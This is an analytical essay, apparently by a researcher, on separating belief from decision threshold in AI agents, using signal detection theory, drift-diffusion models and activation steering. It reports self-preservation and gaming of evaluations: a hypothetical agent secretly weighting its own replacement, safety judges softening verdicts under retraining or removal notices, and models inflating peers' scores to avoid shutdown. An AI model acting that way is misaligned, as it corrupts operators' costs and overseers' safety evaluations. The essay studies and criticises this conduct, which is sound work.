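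Published comparisons of models can have the same problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures how well AI agents recognise tasks they should decline. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d' rises from 1.37 to 1.78, while the criterion also moves considerably towards acting. If the slope for GPT-5.4 were 0.6, which is within the range that Swets found in other fields, moving GPT-5.4 along its own curve to GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate would raise its computed d' to 1.59. This would account for about half of the apparent improvement. Accounting for all of it would take a slope of about 0.25, which seems too extreme. GPT-5.5 is therefore probably better at recognising such tasks, though perhaps by less than the difference in d'.

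### A setting that changes the answers

A language model chooses each word from a set of probabilities, and its *sampling temperature* controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. If there are only two candidate words and one has an 88% chance at a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 98% at 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. Temperature changes how the model turns its scores for the next word into a choice, but not those scores. It might therefore seem to work like a change in payoffs, which moves an observer's criterion without changing the evidence.

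Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this idea on three small models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Cacioli treated a correct answer as the signal and the average log-probability of the answer's words as the evidence, and registered the prediction that temperature would move the criterion but leave the area under the curve almost unchanged.

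Both moved. The area grew by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures for every model on both sets of questions, although the models contained no more knowledge. On one set, the accuracy of the base version of Llama fell from 59% at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest.

The area under the ROC curve grew because high temperatures spread out the log-probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. The set of answers being judged also changed with temperature, whereas in a payoff experiment with people, the tone stays the same whatever criterion the listener uses.

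The spreads were unequal in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, with slopes below one and as low as 0.52. At a slope of 0.52, moving the criterion by one standard deviation of the noise distribution would change the computed d' by 0.48. This is a strong reason not to assume equal spreads in language models, although Cacioli's slopes come from log-probabilities and could differ for a model's decisions about payments.

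Cacioli also tried system prompts that asked for more liberal or more conservative answers, which is closer to what the bank would do. These prompts barely moved the criterion, but the conservative one lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. Cacioli suggests that the prompt disrupted the models' processing. The refusals may also have changed which questions were left to analyse.

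The payment agent could change which cases it judges in a similar way. Suppose half the payments are easy, with a d' of 3, and half are hard, with a d' of 1. If the agent judges them all with its criterion at the midpoint, its overall d' is about 1.8. If higher costs make it refer the hard payments to a human, its overall d' rises to 3, even though it judges each payment as well as before. The bank can avoid this by requiring a rating for every payment, including those the agent would refer. It should also keep the temperature fixed.

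### Raising both costs together

The clearest test for distortion would multiply both error costs by the same amount. If each error costs one unit in one version and ten in the other, the stakes are higher in the second, but the best threshold is 50% in both, so the agent has no reason to move its criterion. If attention takes the same effort in both versions, saving effort can't justify a lower d' at the higher costs. The bank should still collect ratings and compare the areas under the two curves, in case the agent moves its criterion anyway.

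The bank also needs to hold effort and evidence constant. It can give the agent the same records in both versions and prevent it from looking up more. To control reasoning, it could adapt the method of *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which keeps the questions fixed, sets ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and records how many tokens each model uses. A ceiling does not guarantee equal effort, because a model can stop early. Token counts are also a rough guide to effort. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) argues that length is a poor measure of reasoning and instead counts the words whose prediction keeps changing until the later layers of the network. A ceiling of zero would at least rule out a difference in the length of reasoning as an explanation for the result.

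Pairs of nearly identical payments would help to show whether the agent was still reading the details. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built similar pairs of questions about tools. For example, a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room and a bad one in a dangerously wet room, and both questions require the same knowledge. A model that ignores the state of the room treats the two questions alike. A model that is merely too ready to act may answer yes to both, but it still favours the humidifier more strongly in the dry room. The bank could change one decisive detail of a payment, such as whether the customer had confirmed it, and compare the agent's two ratings at each level of stakes.

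The effort of attention, new evidence and unequal spreads would be poor explanations if the area under the curve still fell when the stakes rose. The agent might instead have become more erratic, or the stakes might have changed its view of particular payments, for example by making every foreign transfer look more suspicious.

Repeated runs can distinguish random error from consistent bias. Suppose d' falls from 2 to 1.5 because the higher stakes add random error to each rating. Averaging ten independent ratings of each payment would bring it back to about 1.93. If d' fell because the agent consistently overrates foreign transfers, averaging would leave it near 1.5. The bank could also see which ratings had moved.

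An area below 50% would be stranger still, because the agent would be finding honest payments more suspicious than frauds. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found such reversals when language models judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts. A greater readiness to answer "AI" cannot explain them, because it cannot reverse the order in which a model ranks the texts. But the prompts did not raise the stakes, and the models' later training had made their judgements less sensitive on average. Even a reversal would therefore be evidence that the stakes had distorted judgement only if it appeared when the stakes rose and disappeared when they fell.

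## Which consequences may legitimately move the threshold?

An agent can pass every test for distorted judgement and still move its threshold for a bad reason. Suppose a wrongful block and a missed fraud each cost the bank one unit, as they did before the change of insurer. A manager then tells the payment agent that the bank will replace it if too many customers complain about blocked payments. The agent's probability estimates and its d' of 2 stay the same, but it starts to weigh a wrongful block nine times as heavily as a missed fraud, because complaints about wrongful blocks could get it replaced.

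The agent's threshold rises from 50% to 90% and its criterion from 0 to 1.10, which would be the best criterion if the bank's costs had changed in that way, but they have not. The agent now catches 46% of frauds instead of 84%, and the bank loses about 28 units per hundred payments instead of 16. The agent's beliefs are sound and its choices follow from them, but it applies the wrong costs.

### Judges that know what their verdicts will lead to

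Something similar may happen when developers use one AI model to grade another's answers, which is now a common way to run safety tests. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,520 answers to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one benchmark of general quality, MT-Bench. The answers included harmless responses, refusals, overtly harmful responses and borderline cases, such as an account of how household chemicals react that left out the safety advice.

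Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled each answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts in total. The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. The other three added a short notice about how the scores would affect the model being evaluated. In one version, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In another, they would be permanently removed from use. In the third, models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

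The verdicts mostly softened. The largest fall on the safety benchmarks was in the share of borderline HarmBench answers that DeepSeek-R1 flagged, from 33.1% under the baseline prompt to 23.3% under the deployment notice. Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of wide deployment to make the judges stricter, because a wrong "safe" verdict does more damage if millions of people will use the model. They suggest that any mention of high stakes may trigger a tendency to avoid conflict that the judges acquired in training.

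A simpler possibility is that the judge gives weight to what happens to the model it is judging. Under all three notices, a "safe" verdict spares that model retraining or removal, or gets it deployed, so such a judge would be lenient every time. Testing this would require a notice under which high scores led to the model's removal.

The effect is also smaller and less regular than the headline figure. Gupta and colleagues report average falls across the two safety benchmarks of 3.0 points for retraining, 2.6 for removal and 3.0 for deployment, but the rates in their full tables give average falls of 2.2, 1.3 and 1.2. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 2.4 points more borderline answers under the deployment notice. Of the 72 comparisons on these two benchmarks, 46 show softer verdicts, 16 show harsher ones and 10 show no change. That looks far from chance, but the three notices share a baseline,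 so if a judge happened to be strict in the baseline run, all three comparisons would show leniency.

The baseline prompt also lacked a neutral notice of similar length. The notices repeat the word "safety", which could make a judge more likely to answer "safe" regardless of how it assesses the evidence.

Dong and colleagues check for that kind of preference by asking both whether using a tool would be wise and whether it would be a mistake. In the second version, "no" means acting. If τ is the model's threshold on the evidence and b is its preference for answering "no", its measured threshold for acting is τ + b in the first wording and τ − b in the second. The average of the two gives τ, and half the difference gives b. In four of the 16 models they tested, a preference for "no" explained most of an apparent reluctance to act. Reversing which answer means "harmful" would apply the same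 check to a safety judge.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning behind its 4,560 verdicts under the three notices for words about their consequences, and found none. If that result is right, someone who read the reasoning would have had no warning of the bias. But the search itself may have failed, because its terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which ought to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

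### The verdicts as hits and false alarms

Gupta and colleagues do not calculate d' or c, but both can be calculated from their published rates. The calculation below uses the HarmBench answers and the notice about permanent removal. It counts flagged harmful answers as hits and flagged harmless answers as false alarms. Each cell gives the baseline figure, then the figure with the notice.

| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | d' | c |
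|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.0%, 92.0% | 10.0%, 7.3% | 3.03, 2.86 | −0.23, +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.5%, 73.1% | 9.4%, 5.5% | 1.94, 2.21 | +0.34, +0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7%, 89.3% | 14.0%, 13.3% | 2.19, 2.36 | −0.02, −0.07 |

For Qwen, this looks like a change of strategy. The judge needs stronger evidence before it flags an answer, and its ability to tell harmful from harmless answers falls only slightly. The borderline answers also fit this explanation. If a single criterion had moved, the flagging rate in z-scores should fall by the same amount for every kind of answer. It fell by 0.17 for harmless answers, 0.14 for borderline ones and 0.35 for harmful ones, and sampling error could account for those differences.

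Sampling error could also account for the whole effect, because there are only 150 answers of each kind. If the two conditions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.16 for the change of 0.26 in Qwen's criterion and about 0.32 for the fall of 0.18 in d'. DeepSeek-V3's criterion moved slightly in the opposite direction.

But the conditions are not independent, since each judge saw the same answers in both, and the paired verdicts could show whether chance explains the difference. Qwen flagged six fewer harmful answers and four fewer harmless ones. If ten verdicts softened and none hardened, chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 500 times, but if 20 softened and ten hardened, it would do so about one time in ten. The published rates would be the same in both cases, and Gupta and colleagues give paired tests for only the five largest effects, which do not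 include this one.

A shift in the criterion would be unsurprising. In Laubrock's study of German texts, prompts designed to change the models' response bias moved the criterion reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, but moved d' in only three. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who adds a notice to the prompt may change it unintentionally.

### A cost of flagging or a cost of error

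Suppose Qwen's criterion did move. The judge's task was to decide whether an answer was unsafe. A wrong verdict has costs, but the evaluated model's removal is not one of them, because a low score leads to removal whether or not the score is deserved.

The difference shows up in the formula for the threshold. Let D be the loss that the judge attaches to the model's removal, spread over the verdicts that contribute to it. If the judge counts this loss every time it flags an answer, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP + D, and passing still has one of p × cFN. The threshold becomes

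p* = (cFP + D) / (cFP + cFN)

If both errors cost one unit and D is 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. If D is more than one unit, the threshold is above 100%, and the judge will pass even answers to which it assigns a 100% probability of being harmful.

The judge has a defence, which is that anyone should demand more certainty before doing something irreversible. Courts require stronger proof to convict someone of a crime than to award damages. But this is a reason to fear *mistaken* removals, so the loss belongs only in the cost of a false positive:

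p* = (cFP + D) / (cFP + D + cFN)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 60%, and it stays below 100% no matter how large D becomes. The defence can therefore justify passing more doubtful answers, but never an answer that is certain to be harmful.

It doesn't fit the results very well. Permanent removal should have softened the verdicts more than retraining did, as Gupta and colleagues predicted, but on average it softened them less. The deployment notice should have made the judges stricter, because it raises the cost of missing a harmful answer.

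This kind of caution also belongs with the developer rather than the judge. The notice said that models would be removed for *consistently* low scores, so the developer can require more flagged answers before it removes a model. If the judge is lenient as well, the same concern is counted twice. And if the developer also uses the verdicts to find out which topics a model handles badly, the judge's leniency about removal will make them understate the model's problems.

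A better excuse for the judge's leniency is that the developer seemed to ask for it. The notices began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", which a cooperative reader would take to mean that the context should affect the verdict. A developer who wants the verdict to depend only on the answer can leave the consequences out of the prompt, or mention them and tell the judge to ignore them.

### Whose costs should count?

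Decision theory can show that a threshold is right for a given *loss function*, a rule for scoring how bad each outcome is, but not which loss function to use. The payment agent that feared replacement chose rationally under its own loss function but badly under the bank's, so someone has to decide which one should apply.

The obvious candidates are the costs stated by the operator, the company or person who deploys the agent. The operator can answer for its choice of costs, and an outsider can check whether the agent's threshold matches them. Stated consequences may also make an agent more predictable. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic choices between a safe option and a gamble, then reworded the prompts. Rewording barely changed the models' choices when a bad result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge,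 but changed them much more when a bad result just meant less revenue or fewer trips. They suggest that the prompts in the second group didn't specify whether the model should maximise the quantity or show restraint, so the model decided afresh each time.

Another argument concerns the limits of a developer's authority. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI argues that training them to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to a developer that lets its models replace the costs an operator assigns to errors with their own.

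Relying on the operator may leave out harm to other people. A wrongful block may mean one phone call for the bank but a weekend without medicine for the customer. Most people would want an agent to give some weight to such harm, and OpenAI says it aims to prevent its models from causing serious harm to "our users or others".

But if an agent weighs harm to third parties on its own initiative, it has to supply the numbers itself, and models differ about how much caution each party deserves. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with even odds and an average payoff of ten tokens. They measured the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. A model that cared only about the average would score about 9.5 on their scale, and a lower score means more caution.

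GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.1 for itself, 9.5 for another AI and 8.0 for a human. Kimi K3 scored 9.6, 9.2 and 7.8 in the same order, so it was more cautious for another AI than for itself, while Opus was more cautious for itself than for another AI. The prompts stated the odds, so these differences probably come from how the models valued the outcomes, not from what they expected to happen. An operator who said nothing about caution would get a different threshold from each model.

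It is also unclear who counts as a third party, since models may include other AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model at the expense of the user's task, though nobody had asked them to. According to Fortune (2026), some raised the scores of weak models to keep them above the level at which they would be shut down. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that the cause may be a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a disposition that seems admirable in a payment agent could corrupt the judgments of a model used to assess safety.

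An agent can take third parties seriously without secretly moving its threshold. It can tell the bank that the stated costs seem to ignore the customer, refer the payment to a human, or refuse to continue if the harm is serious enough. The bank can see and correct each of these responses. If the agent quietly applies a different cost ratio, the bank sees only unexpected choices, which a moved belief could equally well have produced.

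The remaining candidate is the agent's own continuation. An agent that the bank has switched off catches no fraud, and replacing it takes time and money, but these losses are the bank's, so the bank can include them in the costs it states. Some people would add that an AI system might have interests of its own, but even if it does, that is a poor reason to let it weigh them secretly in a decision about someone else's payment. People with a personal stake in a case are normally expected to declare it and let someone else judge.

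*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a grading rubric that gives no weight to an AI system's self-preservation. Under the rubric, when a user is considering shutting down an AI system, an aligned answer assesses the plan on its merits and offers to help with the transition. Warnings about transition risks or lost institutional memory count as misaligned if they serve to resist the shutdown. But such warnings can also be true. One check is to ask the same model about replacing an ordinary database when the transition risks are the same. If the model warns the user only when an AI system is at stake, the risks probably didn't prompt the warning.

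Prompts about survival can have large effects, at least on small models. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested the effect of adding a passage to the end of otherwise unchanged test cases. The passage told the model that its mission mattered most and that, once shut down, it would become "nothing more than an inactive, useless entity". This raised the share of risky choices from 8.2% to 46.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1% to 9.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the passage stressed the mission as well as the shutdown, the increase may not come from self-preservation alone.

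### Emotional wording when the costs stay fixed

That passage was emotional as well as threatening. Other researchers have changed only the emotional tone of a prompt. Such a change should not move a threshold if it adds no information about the facts or the costs.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on loan applications, grade appeals and emergency triage, all with explicit rules. In one case, the lender required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. The prompt added either a vivid story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. Across all cases, the stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Changing a decisive fact, such as raising the score to 700, produced the correct new decision 82% of the time, so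 the models were not simply ignoring the prompts.

This is good evidence that sad stories do not make models break clear rules, but it is little evidence about thresholds. A model that assigns a probability near 1 to the applicant falling short will refuse at almost any threshold. Moving the threshold changes decisions only in doubtful cases, and Chun and Elkins deliberately chose cases that the rules settled.

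Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put sentences expressing fear, anger and other emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed very little, and even "I am extremely afraid" had only a modest effect on medical questions. But accuracy can stay the same when the threshold moves, as it did for the payment agent, which was right equally often at cost ratios of 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. For the yes-or-no questions in one benchmark, the share of "yes" answers would have been more informative.

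Doubtful cases are common in medicine, and tone does seem to matter in them. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' messages to sound more emphatic or more hesitant and anxious, with small changes such as adding "really" or "I think". Five models, including GPT-4o, and a group of doctors then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral.

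A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts of a case, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where most of the doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. Hesitant wording still cut GPT-4o's accuracy about which patients needed to be seen from 96.0% to 86.6%. Emphatic wording cut Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy about which patients could manage at home from 78.5% to 67.1%. The doctors' accuracy never changed by more than 2.7 points.

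A moved criterion may explain part of this, since the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewording often increased the tendency. But it does not seem to explain everything. When DeepSeek-R1 decided who needed to be seen, the average of its hit rate and correct-rejection rate was 0.81 for the original descriptions and 0.59 for the emphatic ones. A criterion shift alone could cause that drop only if the model gave nearly every patient the same answer. In that case, its overall accuracy of 62% would mean that about half of the patients needed to be seen, whereas about 85% of the cases in the full benchmark share the same correct answer. The model therefore probably became worse at telling the patients apart, although the emphatic messages came from only two of the benchmark's four sources.

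Even here, the tone may have been evidence. Patients in severe pain tend to describe it more forcefully, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two messages may not be medically equivalent even if doctors make the same recommendation for both. The bank could avoid this problem in its own tests by attributing the emotion to someone who knows nothing about the case, such as a clerk who is anxious about fraud in general but has not seen the payment.

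## Can response times or internal activations show which one moved?

Choices cannot show whether the threshold fell or belief rose uniformly, but the process behind them might. Two people who give the same answers may take different amounts of time to reach them. Researchers can also scan a person's brain during a decision, and in a language model with public weights they can read and change every internal state.

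### Evidence that builds up to a bound

Suppose a human analyst at the bank presses "block" or "pass" for each payment. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options, treats each decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total begins at a *starting point* between two bounds, and the evidence pushes it up or down from moment to moment. The average push is the *drift rate*, which is strongly positive for an obvious fraud, near zero for an ambiguous payment and negative for an honest one. The analyst blocks the payment when the total reaches the upper bound and passes it when the total reaches the lower one, though noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong bound.

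*A Diffusion Model Analysis of Decision Biases Affecting Delayed Recognition* explains that the diffusion model must account for the full distribution of response times, for both right and wrong answers, as well as the share of each answer. The model also separates the time people need to see the stimulus and press the key from decision time.

*Assessing underlying processes of implicit weight bias* describes two places where a bias can enter. The starting point may lie closer to one bound before the stimulus appears, so one answer needs less evidence. Or the drift rate may favour one answer, so evidence for it builds faster. Researchers often interpret the first as a bias in responding and the second as a bias in perception. Both make the favoured answer more common and faster, so *Drift–diffusion modeling reveals that masked faces are preconceived as unfriendly* uses choices and response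 times together to separate them.

A perfectly ambiguous payment has a drift of zero. If the bounds are one unit above and below the midpoint and noise adds a variance of one squared unit per second, an unbiased analyst blocks the payment half of the time and takes one second on average. If the total instead starts x units above the midpoint, the chance of blocking is (1 + x)/2. If it starts at the midpoint but has an extra drift of d units per second, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−2d)). Either a head start of 0.4 or an extra drift of 0.42 raises the chance to 70%.

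| | No bias | Biased starting point | Biased drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ambiguous payments blocked | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average time to block | 1.00 s | 0.68 s | 0.94 s |
| Average time to pass | 1.00 s | 1.21 s | 0.94 s |

With a starting point biased toward blocking, the analyst blocks quickly and passes slowly, because the total starts closer to the block bound. With a biased drift, the two answers take equally long. The effect of a biased starting point also fades as the decision goes on, so the quickest answers are nearly all blocks, while the slowest split evenly. A biased drift acts throughout the decision, so 70% of answers are blocks at every speed.

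Response times can therefore show whether a bias was present from the start or built up with the evidence, but the bank wants to know whether the analyst's threshold or belief moved. If all payments are equally hard to judge, a rational analyst should put both the base rate and the error costs into the starting point, because each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds before any evidence arrives. An analyst who moved the belief by adding 2.20 to the log-odds of every payment from the start would show the same head start. In the study of masked faces, the starting point represents a preconception that someone is unfriendly, which is a belief and not a threshold.

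### Seeing what one wants to see

*Interpreting ambiguous stimuli* (Voss, Rothermund and Brandtstädter, 2008) used the model to separate perceptual from judgemental biases. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing* (Leong, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined it with brain scans of 30 people. Each picture blended a face with a scene, and participants earned 10 cents for correctly judging which was stronger. Before each picture, a teammate or an opponent bet 40 cents on the answer. Participants won 40 cents if a teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, with the reverse for an opponent's bet.

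The bonus depended on the picture, not the person's answer, so both kinds of mistake cost the same. People also knew that the bets carried no information. They therefore had no reason to change their threshold or their belief.

Participants still leaned towards the answer they wanted to be true. A teammate's bet on "scene" made them answer "scene" more often, and an opponent's bet on "scene" made them answer it less often, so reading the word alone cannot explain the effect. Participants with a stronger lean earned less (a correlation of −0.49), and Leong and colleagues report in their supplement that poorer perceptual sensitivity did not explain their lower earnings.

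Four versions of the drift-diffusion model were compared on a measure where lower is better. The version with no bias scored 12,735. Adding a biased starting point lowered this to 12,619, adding a biased drift lowered it to 12,546, and adding both lowered it to 12,535. The biased drift therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Its estimated bias was 0.092, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.168, while the interval for the starting point ran from −0.003 to 0.105 and just included zero.

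The brain scans supported the same conclusion. Wanting to see a face or a scene increased the brain activity that normally accompanies seeing one, and this activity correlated with the bias in drift. The bias in the starting point correlated with how active the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was before the picture appeared.

*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* also found both biases, in people who judged whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. The starting-point bias was significant but tiny, at 0.512, where 0.5 is neutral. In a similar task, *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* found that people who felt threatened had a smaller drift bias towards desirable conclusions than a control group. In the control group, a person's drift bias correlated at 0.92 with how much better they recognised desirable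 factories than undesirable ones. The paper notes that some correlation is expected because the model estimates the drift partly from those same judgements. A drift bias therefore doesn't independently measure what someone perceived.

### A criterion inside the drift

The analyst needs a standard for which evidence pushes the total toward fraud and which pushes it away. Let m be the average strength of the moment-to-moment evidence and κ the strength that counts as neutral. The drift is m − κ. If the payment comes to look more suspicious, m rises by d. If the analyst starts to treat milder signs as suspicious, κ falls by d. Either way the drift rises by d, so the choices and response times are the same. The belief-mover and the threshold-mover were indistinguishable for the same reason, but here the problem arises at each moment within a decision.

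Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, raise the related objection that a response bias can grow during a decision. Suppose both bounds slide downwards at d units per second, so that "block" gets easier to reach and "pass" gets harder. The total then reaches the bounds at exactly the same times as it would if they stayed still and the drift rose by d. They also point out that rewards change the drift rate when people only choose where to move and make no perceptual judgement.

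When some payments are harder to judge than others, a slow decision is a sign that the evidence is weak, so a rational analyst should give more weight to the costs of errors as time passes. This growing bias could appear in the fitted model as a biased drift even though only the threshold had moved.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues could test the drift-diffusion method because their experiments with reproduced lines had already shown which influences changed how long a line looked. They used the same illusion, payoffs and base rates in a version where people answered immediately, which makes response times informative. The illusion produced a distinctive pattern of drift-diffusion estimates, but they concluded that the estimates alone could not show whether a bias was perceptual.

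Wolf and colleagues instead used eye movements to measure perception separately from the decision. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and reported which was faster. The eyes tend to follow a dot at the speed it appears to have. In the second half of the experiment, some people earned ten cents for correctly answering "first" and one cent for correctly answering "second", while the others had these rewards reversed. People's answers shifted towards the better-paid dot, but their eye movements showed no sign that it looked faster to them.

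That is good evidence of a moved threshold, and the rewards gave people good reason to move it, since answering "first" was the better choice whenever its probability was above one in eleven. The people in Leong's experiment had no such reason, so the eye movements do not show that wishes never affect perception.

Wolf and colleagues instead attribute results with ambiguous pictures to people's choice of where to look. In their other experiments, perception changed only when people had that choice. Someone who hopes for a face may look at the parts of a blended picture that show one most clearly, and so take in more evidence of a face. The drift would then rise, and face-related brain activity might too, even though the person correctly judged what they looked at. A payment agent that looks up only the suspicious parts of a customer's record would have the same problem.

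### A common scale of evidence for language models

A language model that answers in one word has no comparable response time, because it passes every payment through the same layers. The length of any written reasoning is a poor substitute. Examining the model's internal states is more promising, as is measuring its decision threshold on a fixed scale of evidence.

The ordinary criterion c depends on the mix of cases in a test, so it is hard to compare between tests. Dong and colleagues avoid this with a test called FLIPACT, the source of the questions about humidifiers in dry and wet rooms. A state v gives the distance from normal, such as −2 for a very dry room and +3 for a dangerously wet one. Each tool changes the state by a signed amount t, such as +2 for a humidifier. The score for using the tool is how much closer to normal it leaves the room:

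ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

The humidifier scores 2 − 0 = 2 in the dry room and 3 − 5 = −2 in the wet one. "Yes" is correct when the score is above zero. Language models annotated what each tool does, but a rule computes every score and correct answer.

Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)])

The curve's slope, a, measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. For Qwen3-8B, a is 0.44 and τ is 2.78, so the curve predicts "yes" 41% of the time for a tool that scores 2 and 11% of the time for one that scores −2. The model partly distinguishes the two tools, but its criterion is high enough that it recommends each less than half the time.

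Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but the criterion could differ between models of the same size. Two releases of Mistral-Small with the same number of parameters had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models that answered without reasoning and had a well-determined criterion, 18 had too high a threshold for acting. The exact values of τ are less reliable than their signs, because the models' answers depended on whether a tool would help but hardly on how much it would help. The median share of "yes" answers was 43% for a score of 1 and 46% for a score of 3.

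Reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, changes the interpretation for some models. Qwen3.5-27B had a crossing point of 3.07 in the original wording, but almost all of that came from a preference for the word "No", and its threshold on the evidence was −0.17. Gemma 2 27B had a crossing point of 2.50 and a threshold on the evidence of 2.80, so a preference for "No" does not explain its reluctance.

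A fixed scale still does not separate belief from threshold. A model may be reluctant to use tools because it underestimates how much they help or because it requires a larger benefit before acting, and τ would be the same in both cases. Dong and colleagues also never varied the error costs. Their test measures a model's criterion, but someone would have to add costs to the questions to find out what moves it.

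### Moving the criterion from inside

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which change from layer to layer. Dong and colleagues looked for the direction in these numbers that best predicted a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model was answering, a technique called activation steering.

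For two models, Dong and colleagues chose the steering direction and strength on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The criterion c fell from 0.75 to 0.42 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.57 to 0.39 for Qwen3.5-27B, while d' changed by only a few hundredths. On When2Call, a test of when to use software tools, the same method raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small called a tool from 37% to 55%. For that test, though, they considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so d' stayed stable partly because of how they selected the strengths.

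Stronger evidence comes from a second step, which trained four models to imitate their own steered copies. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, though in one the shift fell just short of significance. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them. On five other tests, the area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.012.

One of these tests also shows that d' can mislead when the spreads are unequal. On questions about whether a problem contained enough information to solve, d' for Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72 while the area under the curve fell by 0.01. Sensitivity appeared to improve because the criterion had moved by about two standard deviations along a curve with a slope of 1.42.

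It is less clear what the steering changed. After imitating its steered copy, Qwen3-8B recommended acting 30 percentage points more often in the original wording but 11 points less often when the wording was reversed. Comparing the two wordings shows that about 20 of the 30 points came from a bias toward answering "Yes" and about 10 from readiness to act.

Even that readiness could reflect either a belief that tools are more useful or a lower threshold for using them. The steering direction does little to show which. If it represented a belief about the tool, it should reverse when the question asks whether using the tool would be *unwise*, because "Yes" then means the opposite, but it should stay the same if it represented a tendency to answer "Yes". In three Qwen models, the directions for the two wordings were almost unrelated, which fits neither explanation. In Gemma 3 12B, the direction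 for the "unwise" wording was weakly opposed to the original one.

### What a model represents and what its answers use

Steering uses a direction that predicts the model's answers. A *probe*, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict the facts. If the probe can tell fraudulent payments from honest ones, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, whatever the model answers.

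Laubrock compared probes with answers in six base models, trained only to predict text, and in versions trained further to act as assistants. One task used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, a probe ranked every true statement above its false counterpart. The models' own answers were far worse, with a d' of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. The negative value means that Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones.

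Training on example conversations raised these figures to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest the test could measure. The probes were perfect before and after this training, so the models' answers changed greatly without any change in what a probe could read.

A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. Laubrock trained another probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the same two base models, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, ignoring the word "not". Similarly, a fraud probe might have learned to detect foreign transfers instead, and the bank might not notice until it tried the probe on a new group of payments.

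In the task about whether a human or an AI had written a German text, Laubrock also stated the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. This *should* change a credence. The log-odds that a text came from an AI should rise by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

for every text. In the base models they rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, by nearly the same amount for every text. After further training, they rose by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six models, and the rise varied much more from one text to another.

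Part of the overreaction occurred because the trained models gave more extreme answers in general. It also depended on the prompt's wording. For Gemma 3 4B, the log-odds rose by 10.65 when the prompt gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first. These log-odds come from the probabilities of the words "AI" and "human" as answers, so they may include a preference for one word as well as a belief. For the bank, this means that an agent can correctly respond to a new base rate but by the wrong amount.

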